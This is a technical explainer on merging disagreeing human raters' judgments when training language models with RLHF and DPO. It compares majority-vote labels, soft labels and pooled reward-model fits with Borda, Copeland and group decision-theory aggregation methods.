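# Merging several raters' judgments in AI training: before, during or after the model learns

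## How raters' judgments enter training, and the three points at which they can be merged

A large language model is first trained on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. At that stage it can continue almost any passage but has no particular tendency to answer questions well, politely or safely. To make it a usable assistant, developers collect human judgments of its answers and train it again on those judgments. The people who judge, called raters (or annotators or labelers), often disagree. Because training usually produces one model for everyone, their judgments must be merged at some point. Developers can merge them before this second round of training, leave the merging to the training objective, or wait until trained models answer. The same raters' judgments can lead to different answers depending on that choice.

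### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes step by step. A rater sees a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. Sometimes raters rank a longer list of answers, which developers break into pairs. Each pick enters the dataset as a triple: the prompt $x$, the preferred answer $y^+$ and the rejected answer $y^-$.

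Developers next fit a reward model, typically a neural network, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score $r(x,y)$. They assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests in which the gap between two scores fixes the probability that a rater prefers one answer to the other:

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two points gives 0.88. Fitting means choosing the network's weights so that the recorded picks come out as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss over the dataset:

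$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log\left(1+e^{-(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))}\right)$$

A comparison adds little to this sum when the preferred answer already scores well above the rejected one, and a lot when the rejected answer scores higher.

Suppose five raters compare the same two answers, and three pick the first. If $d$ is the first answer's lead in score, the five picks add $3\log(1+e^{-d}) + 2\log(1+e^{d})$ to the training loss, which is smallest at $d = \ln(3/2)$, about 0.41. At that lead, the reward model predicts that 60% of raters prefer the first answer. Minimizing the loss therefore merges the raters' judgments without a vote or a written rule for settling disagreements.

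Raters often give more than a simple choice. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (2025) reports that in many major open projects, individuals give graded feedback, developers reduce it to two or three categories, and fitting the reward model then has the effect of averaging those coarse categories. Much of what a rater expressed about the strength of a preference is therefore lost before anyone considers how to combine different raters' judgments.

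The last step trains the policy, which is the language model seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. Developers push the policy towards answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{base}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\right)$$

The KL term measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training pursues the reward. If training reached the exact optimum, the new probability of each answer would be proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$. With the score lead of 0.41 from the five raters, the odds of the first answer against the second would then grow by a factor of $1.5^{\beta}$, which is 1.5 for $\beta = 1$, about 7.6 for $\beta = 5$ and nearly 58 for $\beta = 10$. If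 the starting model gave only these two answers, with equal probability, the one that two of the five raters preferred would appear in under 2% of replies at $\beta = 10$. Halpern and colleagues make the general point that strong optimization can magnify a merging error that looked minor in the reward model.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does not use a separate reward model. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes it as optimizing a loss directly on the preference labels. Rearranging the formula for the optimal model shows that an answer's score equals $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a constant that is the same for every answer to that prompt. The constant cancels when one score is subtracted from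 another, so developers can put this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss in place of $r$ and train the language model itself on the comparisons. The ratio between the new model's probabilities and the old one's still implies a score for each answer, so DPO also has to reconcile conflicting picks.

### How often raters disagree

*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Mansoor, 2023) shows two comparisons from a public dataset of summaries. In one, 22 raters split 11 to 11 between two summaries of a post about a road trip across the United States. One of the summaries also asked for the best route. In the other comparison, all 22 preferred the same summary of a post about dating a married man.

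Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, measured how common such splits are using the individual judgments behind two datasets whose publishers had released only merged labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, each judged by four raters, who said which answer they preferred and whether the difference was slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each judged by three to five raters, who scored each answer for helpfulness from 1 to 5; Zhang and colleagues took the difference between a rater's two scores as that rater's preference. They counted a pair as diverging when raters disagreed about which answer was better, leaving out pairs on which everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. By this count, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. The original HelpSteer2 release had dropped the pairs with the most disagreement,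 so anyone who trained on it saw less disagreement than its raters had expressed.

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure, with disagreement in 85.3% of cases. The study asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate single answers on five-point scales for toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities, with about three raters per answer on average.

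These percentages are not comparable. Ali and colleagues counted any difference on the scale, so two raters who give an answer a 4 and a 5 disagree, though both may prefer it to the same rival, in which case Zhang and colleagues would have found no conflict. Three people choosing points at random would differ 96% of the time. Ali and colleagues also used gender-related prompts and a model without safety filtering, chosen so that raters would meet problematic answers. The percentages also don't show that MultiPref is more contentious than HelpSteer2. Raters of the two datasets did different tasks, and when Zhang and colleagues counted only pairs with significant preferences on both sides, the order reversed, to 11% for MultiPref and 15% for HelpSteer2. A developer who shows the same two answers to several people can reasonably expect them to conflict on between a tenth and two fifths of pairs.

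### Five raters and three answers

In this example, five raters rank three candidate answers, A, B and C, to a single prompt. Three raters rank A first, B second and C last. The other two rank B first, C second and A last. An answer's win share against another is the fraction of raters who prefer it. The table shows every win share and two ways of adding them up.

| Answer | Win share against A | Win share against B | Win share against C | Sum of win shares (Borda) | Majority wins (Copeland) |
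|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.4 | 0 |

The two totals come from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. The Borda count is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it in the 18th century. Each rater gives an answer one point for every answer they rank below it, so with three answers a first place earns two points and a second place earns one. A collects 6 points, B 7 and C 2. Dividing these points by the five raters gives the sums in the table. Dividing again by the two opponents each answer faces gives the Borda score, which is the answer's average win share. A scores 0.6, B 0.7 and C 0.2. The ranking is the same on all three scales.

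An answer's Copeland score is the number of other answers it beats by majority, however narrow. A beats both rivals three to two, which also makes it the Condorcet winner, the answer that beats every other answer by majority. There may be no Condorcet winner. If three raters rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, every answer loses to another two to one.

Three raters like A best and the other two rank it last, but nobody ranks B last. From these rankings, B wins under Borda and A wins under Copeland. Both totals are correct. They differ because the Borda count reflects how far down raters place an answer, while the Copeland score reflects only which answer wins each pairing. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broad acceptability and repeat the classic complaint that it rewards bland answers over distinctive ones.

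Training on comparisons is similar to running an election, though developers rarely think of it that way. Under idealized conditions, fitting the Bradley-Terry loss to every rater's comparisons ranks answers by their Borda scores, while taking a majority vote on each pair first produces the Copeland ranking. In this case, how developers prepare the data therefore determines whether the finished model leans towards A or B.

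Real training differs from the example in ways that Dai and Fleisig (2024) list in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*. An election has a fixed list of candidates, and a textbook voter ranks all of them. In RLHF, each rater sees only a few of the countless possible answers, different raters see different ones, and the aim is to score answers that nobody has judged. The Borda score then averages over whichever opponents developers happened to sample. Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* similarly warns that DPO's link to the Borda count can break when developers oversample certain kinds of answers or when different groups of people annotate different pairs.

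### Three places to merge

Input-level merging happens before any training. Developers combine the raters' judgments into one label or one ranking, most often by majority vote. In the example, the merged labels are A over B, A over C and B over C, and the two raters' dissent is missing from the data. Zhang and colleagues call majority-vote labels standard in reward modelling.

With process-level merging, the judgments stay separate in the data and the training objective combines them. Each of the five raters contributes three comparisons, and all fifteen go into training. Developers can fit one shared reward model to all the comparisons (a pooled fit), or fit a separate one for each rater or group and combine the scores while training the policy.

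In output-level merging, developers train models to represent different raters, then mix the models, take a vote among them or choose one when a user asks something. They may also set the distribution of answers directly, for instance so that the system answers A 60% of the time and B 40%.

These names have no settled use, though two of them predate language models. Dias and Clímaco (2005), in *Dealing with imprecise information in group multicriteria decisions*, distinguish merging at the "input level" of a decision method, where the group first agrees on its parameters, from merging at the "output level", where each member's results are worked out first and then merged. Mohammadi, Tamburri and Rezaei (2023), in *Unveiling and unraveling aggregation and dispersion fallacies in group MCDM*, use "input-based" and "output-based" in a similar sense. Neither work has a process level. Mohammadi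 and colleagues classify as "input-based" some statistical methods that model everybody's judgments jointly, although the closest equivalent in RLHF, the pooled fit, is a process-level method. The older vocabulary has two terms because the problem it describes has two stages, judgments and then scores. A language model adds a third stage, the policy that produces answers, and so a third place to merge.

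Conitzer and colleagues describe early and late places to insert a voting rule when training language models. They start from a simple version of RLHF in which one person ranks the answers to each prompt, a reward model learns from the ranking, and the language model trains on the reward model's scores. The earliest place for a voting rule is right after the ranking, which is called input-level merging. A jury ranks the same answers instead of one person, and the voting rule combines their rankings into one collective ranking for the reward model to learn from.

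Merging ratings at a later point requires a different kind of reward model, which predicts how a person with given characteristics would rate an answer. Developers generate many profiles of such characteristics to represent the people whom the system will affect, predict a rating for each, and merge the predictions into a single reward. Alternatively, they can use the predicted ratings to simulate a vote and train the language model to imitate the winning answer. A third design skips this training and simulates the vote each time a user sends a prompt. If the vote has several winners, the system could present them as a list of typical answers. These designs come from a position paper and have not been tested in experiments.

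Some methods fall between two of the merging points, and soft labels are the most common example. A soft label records the share of raters who chose each side, here 0.6 for A over B, rather than only the winning side. Developers compute it before training, so in form it is input-level merging. But the Bradley-Terry loss on a single label of 0.6 is exactly one fifth of the total loss on the five separate picks. If every pair has the same number of raters, training on soft labels therefore has the same optimum as training on all the picks, and the objective still reconciles them. However, soft labels don't record which rater made which pick.

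If each pair has a single rater but different people judge different pairs, their judgments are still merged at the process level, because one model learns from all of them to score every answer. This merging is harder to notice because no pair has several labels to combine. DPO trained on majority labels follows an input-level merge, while DPO trained on every rater's separate comparisons merges them at the process level. A simulated vote whose winner becomes a training example is an output-level merge, even though another round of training follows, because models that represent different raters vote over finished answers.

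Constitutional AI falls outside this scheme. People write a list of principles, and a model uses them to judge answers. Halpern and colleagues point out that the list also combines people's views, but this merging happens before anyone has judged an answer.

### The same choice in group decision theory

Operations researchers faced the question of when to merge decades ago, in the analytic hierarchy process. Thomas Saaty developed this method for decisions with several options and several criteria. An expert compares options two at a time and states how many times better one is than the other, usually on a scale up to 9. The analyst puts the answers in a matrix and uses it to calculate a weight for each option, called its priority. The priorities add up to one.

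*Towards secure judgments aggregation in AHP* (Kułakowski, Szybowski and colleagues, 2023) gives formulas for two ways to combine several experts' judgments. In the aggregation of individual judgments (AIJ), the analyst averages the experts' matrices entry by entry and derives priorities from the averaged matrix, which resembles merging labels before training. In the aggregation of individual priorities (AIP), the analyst derives each expert's priorities first and then averages them, which resembles fitting a reward model for each rater and combining the scores.

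An example with three experts and two options, X and Y, shows when the order of merging matters. The first expert judges Y twice as good as X, the second judges Y three times as good, and the third judges X eight times as good as Y, so the ratios of X to Y are 1/2, 1/3 and 8. AIJ takes the geometric mean of these ratios, the cube root of their product, which is about 1.10, so X comes out ahead. AIP starts from the experts' priorities, which are 0.33, 0.25 and 0.89 for X and 0.67, 0.75 and 0.11 for Y. Their geometric means are 0.42 for X and 0.38 for Y, and the ratio is again 1.10. If the priorities are merged by arithmetic mean instead, X gets 0.49 and Y gets 0.51, so Y comes out ahead.

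With more options, the agreement still holds if the analyst also calculates each priority as a geometric mean, by multiplying the entries in an option's row and taking the root. Each option's priority then comes from a single product over all the experts and all the options it is compared with, and the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Kułakowski and Szybowski (2024) state the equivalence for this method in *My part is bigger than yours*.

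The most popular alternative, the eigenvector method, lacks this property. It takes the priorities from the matrix's principal eigenvector (the list of weights that the matrix only rescales when it multiplies them). *Theoretical properties of the eigenvector method* (Bozóki and Csató, 2026) gives an example with two decision-makers and five options. For both people, the first option leads the second by 23.06 to 22.43 on a scale that sums to 100, but if their matrices are merged first, the second option leads by 23.12 to 22.69. The row geometric mean ties these two options at the top in each person's matrix and in the merged one. *Characterization of the row geometric mean ranking with a group consensus axiom* (2017) proves that the row geometric mean is the only way of ranking options from such a matrix that ignores their labels, responds properly to changes in the judgments, and preserves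 any ranking of two options on which all the individuals agree when their matrices are merged by geometric mean.

A single arithmetic step elsewhere in the procedure, such as adding up the criteria, can undo the equivalence. Forman and Peniwati (1996), in *Aggregating Individual Judgments and Priorities with the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, build an example with three people, three equally important criteria and two options. On the first criterion, two people find option 2 twice as good, and the third finds option 1 ninety-nine times as good. The second criterion repeats the pattern, but a different person is the outlier. On the third, all three people find option 2 nine times as good. Each person favours option 2 overall. But if the analyst first merges the judgments by geometric mean, the two extreme ones make option 1 the better option on the first two criteria, and adding up the criteria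 then gives option 1 about 0.53 of the weight. This violates the Pareto principle that a unanimous preference should stand.

Forman and Peniwati still think AIJ suits a group whose members give up their own preferences for the good of an organization and act as one person, because no individual rankings then remain to be violated. They think AIP suits people who act in their own right, with their own values. They allow either the arithmetic or the geometric mean for AIP, but Mohammadi and colleagues reject the arithmetic mean because, they argue, priorities carry information only as ratios. Kułakowski and Szybowski mention that AIP also has the practical advantage of easily handling experts who have each left out different comparisons, as raters of a language model nearly always have.

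The example of the three experts applies almost unchanged to reward models. A Bradley-Terry score is a logarithm, so averaging scores is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the ratios behind them. Suppose three raters compare answers X and Y many times each, and their odds of picking X are 1/2, 1/3 and 8. If developers pool all the picks, X wins 49% of them and the fitted scores favour Y. If they fit one reward model per rater and average the scores, X is ahead by about 0.1. Averaging scores gives more weight to a rater with a strong preference than pooling does, because pooling limits each rater to one full vote per comparison.

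## Merge the labels before training

Developers who collect several judgments per comparison usually merge them before training. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects deliberately keep only the majority label for each pair and treat the dissent as noise. This loses information, but there are better arguments for it than convenience.

### The case for a single label

Majority voting reduces labeling mistakes. Suppose one of two answers contains a factual error, and each rater independently notices it and gives the right label 70% of the time. A majority of three raters then gives the right label 78% of the time, and a majority of five 84%.

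A merged label is also easy to audit. Before training, anyone can look up a pair, see which answer won and dispute the result. If the training objective reconciles the judgments instead, nobody can see how a disagreement was resolved until the reward model is trained. Training on merged labels also takes less compute. In the running example, merging reduces the five raters' fifteen comparisons of three answers to three records, in the chosen-and-rejected format that DPO uses. Merging does not reduce the labelling work, and a developer could use the same fifteen judgments to label fifteen pairs once instead of three pairs five times.

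A majority label depends only on which of the two options in a pair most raters prefer. Three of the five raters prefer A to B, so the label favours A, whatever anyone thinks of C.

The first argument depends on raters who share a standard and sometimes make mistakes applying it. If the population instead splits 60 to 40 on a matter of taste, a majority of five randomly chosen raters will side with the population's minority view 32% of the time.

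*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nvidia filtered and averaged ratings to build a dataset of 40,476 pairs with three to five raters each. Raters scored each pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero, or rejected both answers. If any rater rejected both, the developers removed the pair. Otherwise they kept the three scores closest together, dropped the pair if these spanned more than two points, and rounded their average to a whole number. They left pairs that rounded to zero out of training.

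If five raters score a pair of answers 2, 2, 1, −1 and −2, the three closest scores, 2, 2 and 1, average 1.67. This rounds to 2, meaning that the second answer is better. A three-to-two split is therefore recorded in the data as a clear preference.

After this processing, agreement between raters is 0.89 (weighted Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the filtering and partly to strict recruitment and quality control. Reward models trained on the data scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, about ten points above the previous best. Merged labels can therefore be used to train a strong reward model, but specialist raters and more varied prompts may account for much of the gain.

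### Keeping only the pairs raters agree on

A stricter rule discards every pair on which raters differ. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) tests a similar rule. Several evaluators, each with its own rubric, score answers from the model that is about to be trained, and the developers keep only answers with high scores and little variance between evaluators. Training is shorter because there is less data, but preparation takes more work, the selected set varies somewhat, and the trained model's answers are slightly less diverse. With the stronger base model, a Llama, the method got the best score on a diagnostic preference measure but did not improve results on MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark.

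Unanimity among a few raters may be weak evidence of how the next rater would judge. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) checks this on the HelpSteer3 data by withholding one rater's judgment wherever the remaining raters agree on which response is better. The withheld rater agreed 96% of the time when the others had only mild preferences, and 3.65 percentage points more often, or almost 100% of the time, when they had strong ones. Nvidia's filter makes the second result nearly inevitable. If two raters both score a pair 3, a dissenter would be at least four points away, and the filter would have removed either that score or the whole pair.

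Without such a filter, small panels agree by chance fairly often. If a population splits 60 to 40, three random raters are unanimous 28% of the time, and in nearly a quarter of those cases they all side with the minority. Five raters are unanimous 9% of the time.

In the running example, merging would leave only the label for B over C. The reward model would learn nothing from this prompt about A, the answer the raters disagree about, and A's score would depend on what the model had learned elsewhere.

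### Weighting raters by reliability

Majority voting counts every rater equally. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published an alternative that estimates how reliable each rater is from the judgments themselves. It assumes that every comparison has a hidden true label (first answer better, second answer better, or tie). Each rater $j$ has a confusion matrix $C^{(j)}$, whose entry $C^{(j)}_{tk}$ is the probability that the rater gives label $k$ when the true label is $t$. A perfect rater's matrix has ones on the diagonal, while the matrix of a rater who avoids picking a winner has large entries in the column for ties.

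Nobody knows the true labels or the matrices at the start, so the method alternates between them. With provisional matrices, it calculates the probability $\gamma_{it}$ that the truth for comparison $i$ is $t$:

$$\gamma_{it} = \frac{\pi_t \prod_{j} C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{t'} \pi_{t'} \prod_{j} C^{(j)}_{t',\,y_{ij}}}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the label that rater $j$ gave, and $\pi_t$ is the overall frequency of truth $t$. The method then re-estimates each matrix by counting how often the rater gave each label, weighting every comparison by these probabilities, and updates $\pi_t$ in the same way. After each round, the estimates fit the recorded judgments at least as well as before, but the procedure can settle on a solution that is only locally best.

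The merged label can overturn a majority. Suppose there are no ties and both answers are equally likely to be better before anyone votes. Three raters who are right 60% of the time prefer A, and two who are right 90% of the time prefer B. Each vote for A multiplies the odds for A by 1.5, so the three together give 3.4 to 1. Each vote for B multiplies the odds for B by 9, so the two together give 81 to 1. The probability that B is better is therefore 96%.

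Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply the method to the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 datasets. They take the most probable label for each pair, drop the ties, and give more weight in the training loss to pairs on which reliable raters agree. The table shows results for DPO on MultiPref, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often the trained model's answers beat those of a GPT-4 model, and the AlpacaEval figures are corrected for answer length.

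| Labels and weights | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight labels | 35.55 | 43.70 |
| Equal-weight labels, least confident pairs removed | 36.08 | 45.20 |
| Equal-weight labels, loss weighted by agreement | 35.77 | 42.50 |
| Reliability-based labels | 37.48 | 45.40 |
| Reliability-based labels, loss weighted by agreement | 38.30 | 46.60 |

Most of the gain comes from the new labels. Part of it may come from having fewer labels, because the method classified 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, against 12% under equal weights. Removing the least confident pairs helped less, so discarding doubtful data is unlikely to explain the whole gain. The gains are also uneven. DPO's Arena-Hard score fell from 78.2% to 77.1% when the starting model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

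The reliability scores also need careful interpretation. HelpSteer2 does not identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of judgments as one person. In MultiPref, the lowest scores belonged mainly to people who had labelled too few pairs for a stable estimate.

A deeper problem is that this approach assumes a true label. A person who consistently holds a minority view looks just like a careless one, because both keep disagreeing with the estimated truth. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) instead proposes checking whether raters make the same choice later, under a different wording, and with the two answers in the opposite order. A consistent dissenter would keep full weight, but raters would have to judge the same things repeatedly.

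### Why majority labels produce the Copeland ranking

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, work out which ranking a reward model learns from majority labels. Write $P(y_i \succ y_j)$ for the win share of answer $y_i$ against $y_j$, $r_i$ for the score of $y_i$, and $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ for the Bradley-Terry probability. Their modified loss is

$$\min_r \; -\sum_{i \neq j} \mathbf{1}\!\left[P(y_i \succ y_j) > \tfrac{1}{2}\right] \log \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

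The bracket equals 1 when a majority prefers $y_i$ and 0 otherwise, so each pair enters once, in the majority's direction. Setting the derivative with respect to $r_i$ to zero gives

$$\sum_{k \neq i} \sigma(r_i - r_k) = w_i$$

The right side, $w_i$, is the Copeland score of answer $i$, and the left side is the number of wins that the fitted scores predict for it. Add to each side the half-win an answer would get against itself. The left side is then $\sum_k \sigma(t - r_k)$ evaluated at the answer's own score, $t = r_i$. This function is the same for every answer and increases with $t$, so an answer with more majority wins must have a higher score. Halpern and colleagues use the same argument for the Borda count, with win shares on the right instead of whole wins.

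In the running example, majority labels therefore put A first. A Condorcet winner always comes first under this loss, because it wins every contest and every other answer loses at least one. Xiao and colleagues also prove that the ranking respects unanimity. If everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer ranks higher because it beats the other answer and everything that answer beats.

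These proofs apply when each answer's score can be set independently. A real reward model calculates scores from shared weights, which can break the guarantees. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Ge and colleagues for scores that are a linear function of fixed features. With such scores, the majority loss still reproduces a consistent majority ranking whenever one exists, but the other properties no longer hold.

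Most preference data has only one rater per comparison. Every win share is then 0 or 1, so the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss is identical to the modified one. Xiao and colleagues prove that in this case the ordinary loss already puts a Condorcet winner first. They suggest that this helps explain why RLHF works well despite doing poorly on the axioms of social choice theory. They call the result largely incidental, because it comes from the cost of extra labels.

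The theorem concerns the labels that developers collected, which can differ from what most people think. Suppose a different random rater from the five judges each pair in the running example. A beats both rivals in the data 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). B beats both 40% of the time, since it always beats C and only needs to beat A. In the remaining 24% of cases, the labels form a cycle and all three scores are equal. A, the Condorcet winner among the five raters, is therefore less likely to come first than B.

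Such accidents average out over many similar prompts, though not towards Copeland. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) shows that, for classifiers, drawing one rater's label at random in each round of training has the same expected objective as training on the full shares. A large dataset with one rater per pair is similar, except that each label is drawn only once. The more a network generalizes across its prompts, the closer it should come to the result of training on the full shares.

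### Majority labels do not determine confidence

The equation for $w_i$ does not always have a finite solution. Each term on the left is below 1 at any finite scores, so the two terms for A cannot add up to 2. If the majorities form a consistent ranking and the scores follow it, doubling every score widens every margin and lowers every term of the loss. The loss approaches zero without reaching it, so there is no best fit. A Condorcet winner also rules out a finite best fit, and that is the case where the theorem's guarantee matters most. A finite best fit exists only when a chain of majority wins leads from every answer to every other.

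A small penalty on large scores fixes this. Adding $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i r_i^2$ to the loss changes the condition to $\sum_{k \neq i} \sigma(r_i - r_k) + \lambda r_i = w_i$. The left side still rises with an answer's score, so the Copeland order holds for every positive $\lambda$, and the scores are finite. The gaps between them now depend on $\lambda$. The results for the running example are as follows.

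| Penalty $\lambda$ | A's lead over B | Predicted share preferring A to B | Change in the policy's odds of A over B, at $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.76 | 85% | × 5.8 |
| 0.01 | 3.39 | 97% | × 30 |
| 0.001 | 5.25 | 99.5% | × 190 |

The actual share is 60% in every row. Without a penalty, the length of training determines the size of the lead instead. For a single pair with a fixed step size, the lead grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each doubling of training time eventually adds about 0.7. The policy therefore favours the answer that the labels rank first, by an amount that depends on the developer's settings.

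Large networks rarely reach such extremes, because the same weights must fit thousands of prompts with conflicting labels, but the effect is still visible. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models on majority labels and on every rater's label separately. On MultiPref pairs where no rater opposed the majority, the model trained on majority labels gave the preferred answer an average probability of 0.79, compared with 0.67 for the model trained on individual labels. On HelpSteer2 the figures were 0.75 and 0.72. The two approaches predicted raters' choices with nearly equal accuracy, at 66.3% and 64.8% on MultiPref and 68.3% and 67.8% on HelpSteer2.

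### Merging judgments as fuzzy numbers

Some input-level methods keep a measure of doubt in the merged label. *FGD-Align* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, AAAI 2026) takes its measure from fuzzy group decision-making, a branch of decision theory that represents a vague judgment as a range. It turns each judgment into a triangular fuzzy number, with a low, a central and a high value. "A is clearly better" becomes (0.8, 0.9, 1.0), "A is slightly better" becomes (0.6, 0.7, 0.8), a tie becomes (0.4, 0.5, 0.6), and judgments for B mirror these.

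The method merges judgments in two stages. Within each criterion, such as helpfulness or truthfulness, it starts from the median judgment and repeatedly recalculates a consensus, giving distant judgments little or no weight. It then ranks the raters by closeness to this consensus and takes a weighted average of all their judgments, so outliers still count but have less influence. In the second stage, it combines the criteria, giving more weight to those on which raters agree more. Finally, it averages the low, central and high values of the result to get one number, $\mu$, between 0 and 1.

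If three raters find A clearly better and two find B clearly better on a single criterion, $\mu$ is just under 0.7 on the usual reading of the weighting formula. This favours the majority more than the raw share of 0.6 does.

The training loss is DPO with a soft label. It gives weight $\mu$ to the usual term for the preferred answer and $1-\mu$ to the same term with the answers swapped. Pan and colleagues also tested their merging rule with ordinary DPO, so that the methods they compared differed only in the merging rule. The accuracy figures below are for pairs on which the raters agreed.

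| Merging rule | Training loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | DPO | 0.785 |
| Borda | DPO | 0.785 |
| Condorcet | DPO | 0.795 |
| Copeland | DPO | 0.815 |
| FGD-Align | DPO | 0.855 |
| FGD-Align | DPO with soft labels | 0.900 |

The raters in this comparison were four language models, and the agreement test had 200 items. Copeland beat majority vote by six items, and FGD-Align beat Copeland with the same loss by eight. The untrained model scored 0.710, so training on majority votes gained fifteen items.

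It is also unclear what options the voting rules were applied to. Each MultiPref item has one prompt and two answers. With two answers, the Borda score is the win share, the Copeland score records which answer has the larger share, and a Condorcet winner is the answer with the majority. All three rules must therefore pick the same answer, except perhaps in a tie. The differences between their results must come from tie-breaking, from how the rules combined several criteria, or from chance variation in training, so the table is poor evidence that Copeland beats Borda in general.

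The benefit of the soft label is clearer in the results on human judgments. On the original MultiPref, SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference model, scored 0.895 with majority labels, one item short of FGD-Align's 0.900. But on pairs that divided the raters, SimPO's predicted probabilities were on average 0.40 away from an even split, compared with 0.08 for FGD-Align. Pan and colleagues also sampled answers to prompts with disputed comparisons. Ordinary DPO on majority labels reduced the answers' entropy, a measure of their variety, from 6.66 to 5.75, while FGD-Align raised it to 6.87.

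### Three to two and five to zero

The main objection to majority labels is that they treat a three-to-two vote the same as a five-to-zero vote. Huang and colleagues argue that DPO therefore pushes a model to fit ambiguous pairs with unjustified confidence. Their remedy, weighting the loss by agreement, is mild. With equally reliable raters and the scaling in their main results, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88 and a three-to-two pair gets 0.51. Even an evenly split pair would keep a weight of 0.5. A smaller weight also only slows the movement of the scores, because for a pair considered alone, the weighted loss still keeps falling as the scores move apart.

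A soft label changes the gap between scores that training aims for. With a label of 0.6, the loss is lowest when one score leads the other by 0.41, however long training lasts. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that the observed distribution of labels is the right target whenever raters systematically disagree, and that training on it improves calibration and reduces overfitting.

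Evidence from classification is more modest. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic dialects, found that soft labels had a larger effect on which comments the model and the raters agreed on than on how closely they agreed overall. The soft-label models were only 0.01 to 0.08 better than a simple word-frequency baseline at telling contested comments from unanimous ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

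Small panels also make soft labels unreliable. If 60% of a population prefers A, the share preferring A in a panel of five typically differs from 60% by about 22 points. On CIFAR-10H, an image dataset with many human labels per picture, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh found that cycling through individual votes or sampling them worked better than soft labels when only a few votes were available. With the full set of votes, the methods performed equally well.

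Another reply is to keep the majority's choice but move a fixed fraction of every label, say 10%, to the losing answer. This preserves the Copeland order, since an answer's total still rises with its number of majority wins, and it gives the scores a finite best fit. In the running example, A's score would be about 1.6 higher than B's. But a narrow majority gets the same label as a unanimous one, and in Pan and colleagues' test on MultiPref, DPO with this kind of smoothing scored 0.74, compared with 0.795 for ordinary DPO.

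Soft labels distinguish a narrow majority from a unanimous one, but they can also change the winner. Training on them has the same optimum as training on every rater's picks, so in the running example it puts B first, as the Borda count does.

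## Keep every judgment and fit one reward model

A pooled fit trains one reward model on every rater's picks without merging them first. It needs no voting rule and no estimate of who is reliable.

### The case for the pooled fit

Because the pooled fit keeps every judgment, nobody has to decide before training whether a dissenting pick is a mistake or a sincere view. A dissenter's picks affect the scores as much as anyone else's.

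The size of a majority also matters. If the two raters who rank B first, C second and A last changed their order to C, B, A, B's majority over C would shrink from 5–0 to 3–2, and its sum of win shares would fall from 1.4 to 1.0. A, with 1.2, would then come first, even though the majority labels would be the same as before.

The pooled fit favours broadly acceptable answers, as the Borda count does. A developer who must give all five people the same model has a good reason to choose B because nobody ranks it last.

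### Why the fitted scores follow the Borda count

The proof assumes that each answer has its own freely adjustable score, that raters compare every pair equally often, and that the loss has a finite minimum. It does not assume that raters choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts.

Take one pair of answers, $i$ and $j$. Let $P_{ij}$ be the win share of $i$ against $j$, and let $d = r_i - r_j$ be its lead in score. The pair's contribution to the loss is

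$$-P_{ij}\log\sigma(d) - (1-P_{ij})\log\sigma(-d)$$

Its derivative with respect to $d$ is $\sigma(d) - P_{ij}$, the predicted share minus the actual share. Raising $r_i$ increases the lead of $i$ over every opponent by the same amount, so the derivative of the whole loss with respect to $r_i$ is the sum of these differences. At the minimum it is zero, which gives

$$\sum_{j \neq i} \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \sum_{j \neq i} P_{ij}$$

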